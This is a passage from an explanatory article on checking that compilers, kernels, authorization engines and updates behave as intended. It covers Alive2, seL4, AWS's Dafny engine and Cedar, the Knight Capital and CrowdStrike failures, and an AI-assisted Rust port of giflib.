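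A faulty LLVM optimisation that Alive2 found shows why a test can miss this kind of mistake. The old code added four signed 8-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, from left to right. To save instructions, LLVM computed a + c and b + d together and then added the two sums. Signed 8-bit numbers range from −128 to 127. For 100, −100, 100 and −100, the old running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within range. In the new code, a + c is 200, which overflows and gives poison. A processor that wraps around would still get the right answer, since 200 becomes −56, −200 becomes 56, and they add up to 0. But a later optimisation may rely on the absence of overflow. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by removing the no-overflow flag from the new additions.

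### What Alive2 finds and what it leaves unchecked

Alive2 unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so its approval covers only runs within that limit. If an optimisation packs 32 rounds of a loop into one, Alive2 has to unroll the old loop 64 times to cover two rounds of the new one. Higher limits make the solver run out of time or memory more often.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's test suite. These tests seldom fail, because they compare LLVM's output with what a developer expected, and the developer may have made the same mistake as the optimiser. Alive2 reported 121 violations, 15 of them from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail whenever an outside tool is attached. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, and 28 of them had fixes by publication.

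Some of the bugs arose because LLVM's developers had not agreed on what their intermediate language meant. There were at least five possible rules for how the `select` instruction should treat poison, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones. Another 43 violations involved `undef`, an unknown value that can change each time the program uses it. If a is `undef`, a + a can be odd, although 2 × a cannot, so replacing the multiplication with the addition is wrong. The work led to eight corrections to LLVM's language manual.

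The researchers tested Alive2 on 36 known bugs chosen at random from public reports, and it caught 29. Five of the misses came from Alive2's simplified treatment of memory, one from an infinite loop, and one from a loop that had to run about 65,000 times before the bug appeared.

Coverage was much lower on whole applications. Compiling the database SQLite gave Alive2 about 12,200 pairs of differing functions. It proved 2,314 of them correct (fewer than one in five), subject to the loop limit, and found violations in 38. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200 and could not handle 7,543 because they used unsupported features.

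*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLVM's developers now use Alive2 widely to vet optimisations before accepting them, and that LLVM has deprecated `undef`. Alive2 is still limited by timeouts and its loop limit. It also has to check each integer size separately, so a proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones.

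Their own tool, Trivet, avoids these limits by having a language model help write a proof in Lean. Ordinary code first splits the proof into cases according to where overflow or other undefined behaviour can occur. It settles the routine cases and leaves gaps for the model to fill. The model also looks for a counterexample at the same time. Lean checks whichever result comes first, so nobody has to trust the model.

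Trivet proved all 74 correct optimisations in a set of 148 and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Thirty of the correct optimisations had no loops and used fixed integer sizes, so Alive2 could in principle handle them. It proved 20 and timed out on the other ten. Without the prepared cases, the model produced 26 fewer proofs. But the 148 optimisations were individual rewrites, with loops only of a restricted kind, so the result is little guide to how Trivet would do on the SQLite functions that Alive2 had to skip.

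### The machine code of the seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers had already proved that about 9,500 lines of its C code meet a specification, but a processor runs the machine code that gcc makes from the C. A bug in gcc could have made the proof worthless in practice.

Sewell and colleagues first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert. They weren't satisfied with the result, because the seL4 proofs use a different proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and a different formal description of C. That description might disagree with CompCert's, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) adds that CompCert produces slower code than gcc. Sewell and colleagues therefore kept gcc and checked its output.

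Their tool starts from the finished machine code. A decompiler works out what each piece of code does to the processor's registers and memory, and proves its description correct against a formal model of ARM processors. In one of their examples, gcc compiles a C function that returns `(i+j)/2` for unsigned integers into an addition, a one-bit right shift and a return, and the decompiler recovers "add with wrap-around, then shift". The tool then puts the C and the decompiled code into a common form, and SMT solvers check that equal inputs lead to equal outputs.

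This function has the same overflow fault as the midpoint calculation, but the check would still succeed because the machine code has the fault too. In seL4, the earlier proof about the source code rules out such faults.

The tool compares one function at a time and, like Godlin and Strichman's method, assumes that matching inner calls agree. For a loop with no small fixed limit, it searches for matching points in the two versions and for a relational invariant that links them. Unlike Alive2's unrolling, this covers any number of iterations. The researchers ran the tool on two builds of seL4, one at gcc's optimisation level 1 and one at level 2, the kernel's normal setting.

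| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned: function operates the hardware directly | 21 | 13 |
| Abandoned: gcc merged such a function into this one | 2 | 47 |
| Abandoned: nested loops | 3 | 2 |
| Time spent on proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the tool proved every function that the source-code proof had covered. That proof also left out the 21 hardware functions, and the three with nested loops run only when the system starts. At level 2, gcc merged hardware operations into many more functions. It also restructured loops so heavily that the tool often found no matching points, which caused most of the 18 failures. Compiling at level 1 to get the complete proof makes system calls 15 to 20% slower.

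The researchers also had to adapt the kernel to the tool. They changed some data types so that the compiler could lay out records in memory in only one way, and they rewrote parts of two functions. They found no bugs in gcc, but the seL4 team had run into compiler bugs before and had already worked around all the ones it knew of.

Keeping such a tool working takes continual effort. During the original project, the researchers had to adjust it each time they changed gcc versions. In September 2025, Spinale said the tool still needed updating for changes in seL4 and gcc. He was rewriting it and had finished the part that checks proofs, but not the part that searches for them. His longer-term goals included support for 64-bit ARM processors and level 2. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, other developers had meanwhile built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

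### Comparing one compiler version with the next

Microsoft's .NET platform includes a just-in-time compiler, which can compile a program on the user's own machine, so a bad compiler update can break software that was already installed and working. In *Will You Still Compile Me Tomorrow?* (2013), Hawblitzel, Lahiri and colleagues check for this by compiling the same program with the old and new versions of the compiler and using SymDiff to compare the two pieces of machine code. The comparison doesn't use the source code.

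Comparing the output of two compiler versions is easier than comparing code before and after optimisation, because most compiler updates leave most of the output unchanged. The researchers compared versions a month apart over seven months, using 29,300 pairs of compiled functions. For x86 processors, about 90% of the pairs contained exactly the same instructions, so there was nothing to prove. For ARM, whose code generator was newer, the figure was below 70%. Overall, the tool raised false alarms on 2.2% of pairs. The rate was about 19% when the researchers used it to compare optimised with unoptimised code, and 29% when they compared x86 with ARM code.

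The low rate comes partly from shortcuts that can hide real differences. The tool unrolls loops only twice and treats integers as if they never overflow. To measure the effect, the researchers put one random error into the newer version of each of 630 pairs. The tool still reported 69 pairs as equivalent. It was right about 50 of them because the error had no effect, for example when it changed a register that the function never used again. It missed a real difference in the other 19, or 3% of the 630 pairs.

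Microsoft's testers then ran the tool on more than 500,000 functions and found 12 bugs that extensive testing had missed. Six made programs behave wrongly, for instance by calling the wrong support function. The other six only made programs slower. The tool flagged these six because the new code called a different support function or repeated a calculation. The programs still behaved correctly, so these were false alarms about correctness, but they were useful to the developers.

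To catch bugs that both versions share, Hawblitzel and colleagues suggest using translation validation to check one version of the compiler thoroughly against source code, then comparing each later version with that one.

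## Amazon's replacement of its authorization engine

The authorization engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, decides whether to allow each request to AWS services. When AWS set out to replace the engine, the documentation had gaps, so the only complete record of the engine's behaviour was its Java code, which had been in use for about a decade. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recovered a specification from the old engine, proved a new engine correct against that specification, and then ran both engines on live requests.

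The engine takes a request and a list of policies. Each policy contains rules that allow or deny certain users certain actions on certain resources. For example, a rule might let the user eve read and write files in her own folder whose names match `photo-*.jpg`, where the star stands for any text. The engine allows a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

The full policy language is much more complicated. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin, 2022) notes that the language's guide runs to 111 pages and that one request can involve dozens of policies. More than 200 services rely on the engine, which handles over 1.2 billion requests a second, according to AWS's *An unexpected discovery*. Wrongly denying a request can stop a customer's application from working, and wrongly allowing one can expose its data. McLaughlin's example of a risky change is adding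 the word "or" to the language. This would make policies shorter, but a mistake could cause either kind of error for existing customers.

### Why the team wrote a new engine

The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct. The available tools, OpenJML and KeY, did not handle the engine's exceptions or objects that change while the program runs well. Their specification language was also too limited, because the team wanted to prove theorems about the specification as well as run it against the old engine.

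They therefore wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. The verifier turns these statements into formulas for an SMT solver, and the programmer adds intermediate steps where the solver can't find a proof on its own. The project took four years. The team spent about a third of its effort on the specification, code and proofs, a third on a compiler and a third on testing.

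### Recovering the specification

The team read the Java code and documentation and specified the behaviour they found as simple functions, without trying to make them fast. Because the specification was a program, they could compare it with the old engine before proving anything. Dafny could not yet compile to Java in early 2020, so they first wrote a temporary version in Scala, a language that works easily with Java. The Scala version took two months and came to 1,100 lines.

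A random request almost never satisfies a random policy, so with purely random inputs both programs would have refused nearly every request, and most of the code would never have run. The team therefore wrote generators that produced matching policies and requests with high probability, using realistic service names and network addresses. After about three person-months of work, the tests reached 83% of the instructions and 72% of the branches. They had exposed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine, and the team corrected the specification.

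The team also proved 52 theorems about the specification, because matching the old engine doesn't show that the old engine's behaviour makes sense. One theorem is that a rule denying a request always overrides any that allow it. Another is that two wildcard stars in a row match exactly the same text as one. A failed proof could have meant a mistake in the specification or unexpected behaviour in the old engine.

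### From specification to readable Java

The specification's rules for matching a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg` with a text are short:

- If both are empty, they match. If only the pattern is empty, they don't.
- If only the text is empty, the pattern must consist entirely of stars.
- If the pattern starts with a star, there are two ways to succeed: drop the star and match the rest of the pattern, or keep the star and drop the first character of the text.
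- Otherwise, the first characters must be equal, or the pattern must have a question mark there, and the remainders must match.

For the pattern `*a` and the text `ba`, dropping the star fails because `a` doesn't match `ba`. Keeping the star and dropping the `b` leaves `*a` and `a`. Dropping the star then leaves `a` and `a`, which match. With several stars, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the input. The production version moves two position counters through the pattern and the text, and its worst-case time grows only with the square of the length. Dafny checked that the two versions return the same answer for every pattern and text. The fast version has 220 lines, including 111 that are needed only for the proof and that the compiler removes.

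The team proved the rest of the engine in the same way, with one fast method for nearly every function in the specification. The finished project had 2,751 lines of working Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines described the parts of Java's standard library that the engine uses. Dafny accepts these descriptions without proof. For example, one states that Java's `addAll` adds the contents of one list to the end of another. *A toolkit for automated testing of Dafny* warns that a wrong description can introduce bugs even if the library and the compiler are both correct.

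Dafny's standard compiler produces Java that is slow and hard to read, so the team wrote a second compiler for a restricted part of the language. This compiler translates almost line by line and keeps the programmer's variable names. Engineers who ran the old engine but didn't know Dafny could review the new engine as ordinary Java. McLaughlin adds that they could also edit the Java directly in an emergency.

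Nobody has proved this second compiler correct, so it is part of the trusted base. The team ran a separate checker on the generated Java to rule out certain errors, such as using an object that doesn't exist. They also generated random programs, compiled each with both compilers and compared the results. This exposed several bugs in the new compiler.

The proofs were hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the two were unrelated, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs to rely less on the solver's automatic search. In the module that handles text, the proof grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of statements with fragile proofs fell from 41 to 4.

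### Comparing the two engines on live requests

The team then shadow-tested the new engine by having both engines decide the same live requests while using only the old one's answers. This is safe for an authorization engine because deciding a request twice has no side effects. If a service charges credit cards or deletes files, its engineers first have to stop the shadow version from repeating those actions.

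Throughout 2023, the team ran the new engine this way, starting with 0.1% of requests and increasing the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer. They went through eight versions and found seven mismatches, all caused by mistakes or omissions in the specification.

One mismatch arose because the team had left out milliseconds to keep the specification and proofs simple. They reasoned that nobody would need such precision, since a policy change can take seconds to spread through a worldwide system. But the old engine kept milliseconds, so some requests got different answers. For example, if a rule allows access up to and including 12:00:00.500, the old engine refuses a request that arrives at 12:00:00.700. An engine that ignores milliseconds treats both times as 12:00:00 and allows the request. Other mismatches came from unusual wildcard patterns and from the way the engines represented Unicode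 text. The team fixed each one as it appeared.

The proof could not have revealed any of the seven differences, or the 13 that the earlier tests found, because it compares the new code with the specification, and the two matched. Without a comparison with the old engine, the team could have proved the new one correct and still changed the answers that customers relied on.

The documentation would have been an unreliable substitute for the old engine. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate model of how AWS combines different types of policies. The model agreed with the engine's Java code on all of about 1,500 test cases, but a program the researchers wrote from the public documentation got two kinds of unusual case wrong. AWS responded by changing the documentation rather than the engine.

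The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ live requests. In early 2024, AWS put it into service and kept the old engine running as the shadow for a month. AWS again found no differences and switched the old engine off, and it says "no one noticed" the replacement.

### What 10¹⁵ matching answers establish

By the rule of three, 10¹⁵ independent tests without a mismatch give an upper bound of three mismatches per 10¹⁵ requests. At 1.2 billion requests a second, the engine handles about 1.04 × 10¹⁴ a day, so the bound allows about one mismatch every three days. If the month with the roles reversed covered every request, it added about three times as many comparisons and lowered the bound to fewer than one mismatch every ten days.

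The real bound is looser because live requests are not independent. A program may send the same request thousands of times an hour under the same policies. 10¹⁵ requests are only about ten days of the engine's full traffic, so a rule that matters only at the end of the tax year may not have come up at all.

The proof is most useful for these rare requests because it also covers inputs that no customer has sent yet. Any remaining mismatch must therefore come from a gap in the specification or a fault in part of the trusted base, such as the compiler or the descriptions of Java's library.

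### Speed and later changes

The new engine is also faster. Average decision time fell by 65% across all services, which makes the engine nearly three times as fast. On four busy services that the team studied closely, the average fell by 69% and the 99.9th-percentile time, which only one request in a thousand exceeds, fell by 85%. AWS gave a lower figure of 50% faster.

Part of the gain came from rewriting old code, which the team could have done without proofs. But the shadow tests revealed cases where the new engine was slow. The team removed repeated calculations and unnecessary copying, proved that the faster code met the same specification, and included it in the next shadow version. None of these optimisations caused a mismatch.

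A new feature requires a change to the specification, so the team must also prove that the new specification gives the old answers for existing policies. *Reasoning about Deltas* (Syeda, 2022) explains that if both specifications define a type called "policy", Dafny treats the two as unrelated types, even when their definitions are identical. Somebody has to write a function that converts one into the other before Dafny can compare the answers. Syeda presented typeCart, a tool that writes these functions automatically. In 2022 it handled only types whose definitions were the same in both versions, and support for changed types was still in development.

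### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

AWS used a different method for Cedar, an open-source language in which developers write access rules for their own applications. Cedar had no older engine whose behavior it had to match. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call their method verification-guided development. They write a simple model of Cedar in Lean and prove theorems about it, write the production code separately in Rust, and run both on random inputs to check that they agree.

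The proofs cover only the Lean model, so they give less assurance about the production code than the Dafny proofs do. In return, the developers can write ordinary Rust and use its libraries. They considered compiling the model into C and running that instead of the Rust code, but few programmers know Lean, and the generated C would have been hard to debug. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines and the production code had 15,693.

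The developers found 25 bugs in this way, four through proofs and 21 through tests:

| Check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing Rust and Lean decisions on requests | 6 |
| Comparing Rust and Lean checks of policies for type errors | 4 |
| Printing or formatting a policy and reading it back | 8 |
| Running approved policies to see whether type errors occur | 3 |

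All four bugs found by proof were in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One bug could make the validator run forever. Lean accepts a function only with a proof that it finishes, and the developers found the bug while writing that proof. Random tests had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

Only ten of the 21 bugs found by testing came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and the Rust code wasn't always at fault. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid network address. In another, the two versions counted the length of a text differently, because "length" can mean bytes, Unicode code points or the characters a reader sees. The developers dropped that feature because they decided it would confuse users.

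Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three were triggered only by inputs that the generators produced too rarely or not at all. Three involved badly formed policies or schemas, which the generators didn't produce systematically, and the last three were in functions that no test called. The choice of generator matters even when the tests run every line of code. In one generator's output, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. The developers added another generator that reduced the share to 9.7%.

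*Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) reports that by 2026 the tests were running for about 12 hours every night on fresh inputs. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million comparisons a night. A night without mismatches would put an upper bound of three in 100 million on the mismatch rate for inputs like those the generators produce.

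AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* says that a new version can't be released until the model, the proofs and the comparison tests are all up to date. If the Lean model and the Rust code disagree, the release therefore has to wait until somebody works out which of them is wrong. Käldström adds that a feature keeps its "experimental" label until it has a Lean model and passes the tests.

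The amount of work the rule requires varies widely with the feature. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that adding dates and durations to the model and its proofs took 26 working days, while adding tags (labels that users attach to resources) took one. Further work on SymCert, a verified tool that translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, took eight days for dates and four for tags. SymCert can check whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests, so someone who reorganises their access rules can get a proof that nobody has gained or lost access.

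Torlak first tried to prove SymCert's translator correct in Dafny. The proof took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of the language, and it was fragile and hard to maintain. Cedar's main model had also started in Dafny. *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (2023) proposed moving it to Lean because the longest proofs needed more detailed human guidance than Dafny's automation was designed for.

Code around the tested core can still fail. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, described a fault in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the Rust evaluator. CedarJava passes data in a format that reserves certain names for special objects, but it didn't stop ordinary data from using those names. If an outsider could choose the names, the evaluator could treat plain data as a reference to a user or resource, and a policy that relied on that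 data could give the wrong answer. Cedar's developers have since fixed the fault. Comparing the evaluator with its Lean model would not have exposed it, because CedarJava garbled the data before the evaluator received it.

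## Two updates that failed in production: Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

When engineers can't shadow-test an update as AWS did, they rely on tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the new version can't affect anything real. They may then use a staged release, installing the update on a small share of machines first and on more only if nothing goes wrong. The stockbroker Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike both had some of these checks in place when their updates failed.

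### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox for a trading program might consist of a few servers set up like the real ones, a copy of the database, and small programs that stand in for the stock exchanges. These return prepared answers, so the trading program can send orders without buying any shares. Testers feed in orders recorded on an earlier day, or made-up ones, and compare the results with those of the old version.

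Recordings work well as long as the new version behaves like the old one. If the new version sends an order that the old one never sent, the recording contains no reply to it, so the stand-in for the exchange has to generate one. How accurate that reply is depends on how well the stand-in's programmer understood the real exchange.

Test data also tends to be tidier than real data, which is why AWS's live requests exposed mismatches that its generated ones had missed.

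Real load is even harder to copy. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft updated a service behind its Azure AI products in Sweden at a busy time of day. The update emptied the service's caches of recently used information, and two other defects made most lookups bypass the caches. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, traffic to the system holding the original information rose to about 20 times its normal level, and customers had trouble for almost six hours. In a sandbox with little traffic, the same update might have caused only a brief slowdown.

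Finally, a sandbox usually contains one version of each program. During a staged release, old and new versions run side by side for minutes or weeks, often reading the same data and exchanging messages. Testing each version separately doesn't cover these interactions.

### The arithmetic of a staged release

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a typical staged release at Microsoft. Azure Front Door carries internet traffic to customers' applications through more than 200 sites around the world. A change to its settings goes first to a few trial sites, known as canaries, and then to larger and larger groups. Before each step, an automatic check compares error rates and delays with strict limits. If a stage fails, the system can roll back to the last settings known to work. Engineers also schedule a wait between stages, called "bake time", so that slower faults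 can appear.

If a fault hits each machine independently with probability p, the chance that it hits at least one machine in a group of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault hits one machine in 10,000 and the first group has 1,000 machines, this chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

| Share of machines hit | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
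| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

The 95% is the rule of three again, since 30,000 is three divided by one in 10,000.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone would attribute a single failure to the update. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes each day for other reasons. A group of 30,000 then has about 30 crashes a day, give or take five or six, and the new fault adds only three. The group would need about 900,000 machines for the increase to be three times the typical random variation. At that size, the fault adds 90 crashes a day to the usual 900.

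A small first group is still useful because it reliably catches the faults that would hit most machines. A fault that hits one machine in 10,000 would crash only 100 in a fleet of a million, even if nobody noticed it during the release.

The calculation also assumes that the fault has time to appear and that the stages stay separate. Both assumptions failed in another Azure outage, on 30 September 2026. Microsoft had paused updates to a group of network gateways, and when the pause expired, many of them resumed at almost the same time. Each gateway had a backup machine, which was supposed to update only after the first was working again. But the health check passed machines that had restarted and not yet recovered their settings, so the update moved on to the backups and some customers lost both machines.

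### Knight Capital: one old server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order-routing program made trades that cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had done this too, and used a counter to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

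In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that handled small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The staged release probably gave no warning because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

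That morning, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, about 19,000 per order, totaling 397 million shares.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by rolling back the new code on the seven servers that were working. New orders still carried the flag, and those servers still had the Power Peg code, so the flag now started it there too.

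The new code did what Knight wanted, and the old code had caused no trouble for years because no order set its flag. The danger came from running both versions at once, because the flag meant something different in each. Comparing the old and new code on the orders in use in 2005 would not have revealed the broken counter either, because orders with the flag were not permitted inputs until Knight changed that in 2012.

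A new flag would have been safer, because a server still running the old code would not have started Power Peg in response to it. Knight could also have deleted Power Peg from all eight servers and confirmed that it was gone before sending any orders with the old flag. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop sending the flag before removing the new code.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

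Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a check would have helped whatever the cause, because no version of the program should send millions of orders in response to 212. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

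### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 inputs

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches for attacks and runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules as data files, more often than it updates the sensor's code. On 19 July 2024, one of these files, Channel File 291, sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

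CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor release five months earlier. That release added a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that programs on a computer use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

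Nobody noticed because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't have to look up the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases all had this wildcard, the rule type passed a stress test, and the first few sets of real rules worked.

One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 fields, and approved it. When the sensor next received a notification about a named pipe, it looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read the memory after the end of the list, treated the contents as the address of a piece of text, and crashed Windows when it tried to read from that address.

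The validator couldn't have caught the fault by checking files more carefully against the definition, because the definition didn't match the sensor. Similarly, no proof against AWS's specification could have revealed the mistakes in that specification. In both cases, the missing check was a comparison with the running program.

The simplest such check would have been to load the finished file on one Windows computer with the real sensor and open a named pipe. CrowdStrike had tested the first rules of this type this way but didn't require it for later ones. A staged release, which CrowdStrike didn't use for these files, would have caught the fault almost as easily. If each of the ten machines in a first group had only a 50% chance of crashing during the waiting time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one crash would have been 99.9%.

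By the time it published the analysis on 6 August, the company had made or scheduled a change for each gap:

| Gap | Change | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values | They now compare them for every rule type | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor didn't check the length of the list before reading | It checks the length first | Written 25 July, general release due 9 August |
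| The sensor supplied only 20 values | It supplies 21 | General release due 9 August |
| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests try a specific value in every field | Done by 6 August |
| The validator assumed 21 values | It checks how many the sensor really supplies | Due 19 August |
| New rules skipped the tests given to the first ones | Every new rule goes through testing | Done by 6 August |
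| Files went out without stages | Files go to successive groups, and customers can choose when to install them | Done by 6 August |

The build check would have caught the mistake in February, before any customer had the code. The length check would have made it harmless by letting the sensor reject the rule instead of crashing. The last change is the most general because it would also limit the damage from faults nobody has thought to test for.

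CrowdStrike emphasises that the file was configuration data, not code. This distinction matters little when checking behaviour, because changing the data made the same program do something it had never done before. Microsoft certifies each new version of the sensor after extensive tests, but those tests use the rule files that exist at the time.

### Similar failures since 2024

Security companies send such files quickly because attackers change their methods from day to day. Cloudflare (2025), whose network protects and speeds up websites, gave this reason for sending a new file to its entire network every few minutes. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. On 18 November 2025, the file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, and much of the network failed for about three hours. Frequent updates can still be released in stages,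 as with Azure Front Door, which updates its attack signatures daily, with more than 12 hours of waiting time during the release.

Cloudflare's fault was harder to diagnose because old and new versions were running at the same time. Engineers were gradually changing permissions on a database, and the query that produced the file returned duplicate entries only when it ran on a part they had already changed. Every five minutes, the network could receive a good file or a bad one. The engineers suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare was also replacing its traffic-handling software. The new version returned error pages, while the old one stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. The engineers ended the main outage by restoring an older file.

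Azure Front Door's outage of 29 October 2025 is more troubling because the faulty update went through a staged release and passed every check. A series of customer changes, processed by two versions of the control software, produced settings that the traffic servers could not handle properly. The servers loaded them successfully and crashed only later, while clearing old settings from memory. By then, the release had spread worldwide and replaced the saved copy of the last settings known to work, so the rollback copy also contained the fault. Restarting a crashed server meant reloading hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about 4.5 hours.

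Microsoft has since made the servers finish all processing of new settings before reporting success, so Tiwari and colleagues expect a fault of this kind to show up within ten seconds at each stage. They also planned tests across several versions of the control software, and a separate process on every server that would load new settings first and carry no customer traffic. Because of the extra stages and waiting, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to spread worldwide, up from five to ten.

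No waiting period is long enough to expose every fault. In July 2026, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its package of e-mail and office programs. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. A defect in it made parts of a program wait for each other under heavy load, and the problem was worse on processors with more cores. The tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, adds that the mix of test traffic differed from that of real traffic.

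On 12 November, three conditions coincided: some servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says that the servers should normally have handled all three together. Instead, servers began to freeze, and their traffic moved to others, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the duration as almost 24 hours.

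However many machines had received the change first in July, they would have revealed this defect only under a similar load. Rollback was also little help. Microsoft said its usual tools couldn't quickly reverse a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the affected code's old behaviour.

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists eight other outages in the same week. Apple blamed an internal update for one, and a patch for security flaws reportedly slowed the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to fixing such flaws, but Hochstein found explicit evidence of patching only in the NSA's case.

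## AI translations of libraries and tools into Rust

Moving a program to another language changes every line, and software owners long avoided it because of the cost. AWS spent four years replacing its authorization engine. In 2026, AI systems began to finish whole rewrites in days or weeks, which left checking that the new program behaves like the old one as the main work. Many of these projects chose Rust because its compiler rejects most memory errors, such as using memory the program has already freed. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) attributes up to 70% of high-severity security flaws to memory errors.

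### Google's replacement of giflib

giflib is a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads and writes GIF images. Image libraries attract attackers because programs use them to open files from strangers. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the company's Rust version of giflib as a remedy for memory flaws. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report, describes how the Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils made it with Gemini, the company's AI model. They used differential fuzzing, which means running both versions on very many automatically generated inputs, as part of a loop:

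1. **Translate.** Gemini reads the C code and writes a Rust version. The engineers kept the original function names and data definitions, so that existing C programs could use the new library.
2. **Generate inputs.** These include real GIF files and files that a fuzzer makes.
3. **Compare.** Both versions decode the same file, and a program checks whether the resulting images match bit for bit.
4. **Repair.** If the versions disagree, Gemini revises the Rust code and the comparison starts again.

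A fuzzer typically starts from valid files, changes some of their bytes at random, and keeps the changed files that make the program run new parts of its code. Purely random bytes would be nearly useless here, because every GIF file begins with the letters "GIF" and the library would immediately reject almost all random files.

The repair step can make a large difference. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on translating 2,653 C programs into Rust. Repeated repair raised the success rate of the best model, GPT-4o, from 54% to 80%.

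Google's system decoded more than 30 million real GIFs. By the rule of three, that many independent matches would put the mismatch rate at no more than one in ten million for files like those in the collection. The fuzzer ran for six days and 200 million rounds. These rounds don't give a similar bound, because a fuzzer looks for unusual files rather than sampling the ones people open. They are useful because they include damaged and malicious files, which are rare among ordinary pictures.

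### Faults in the old version

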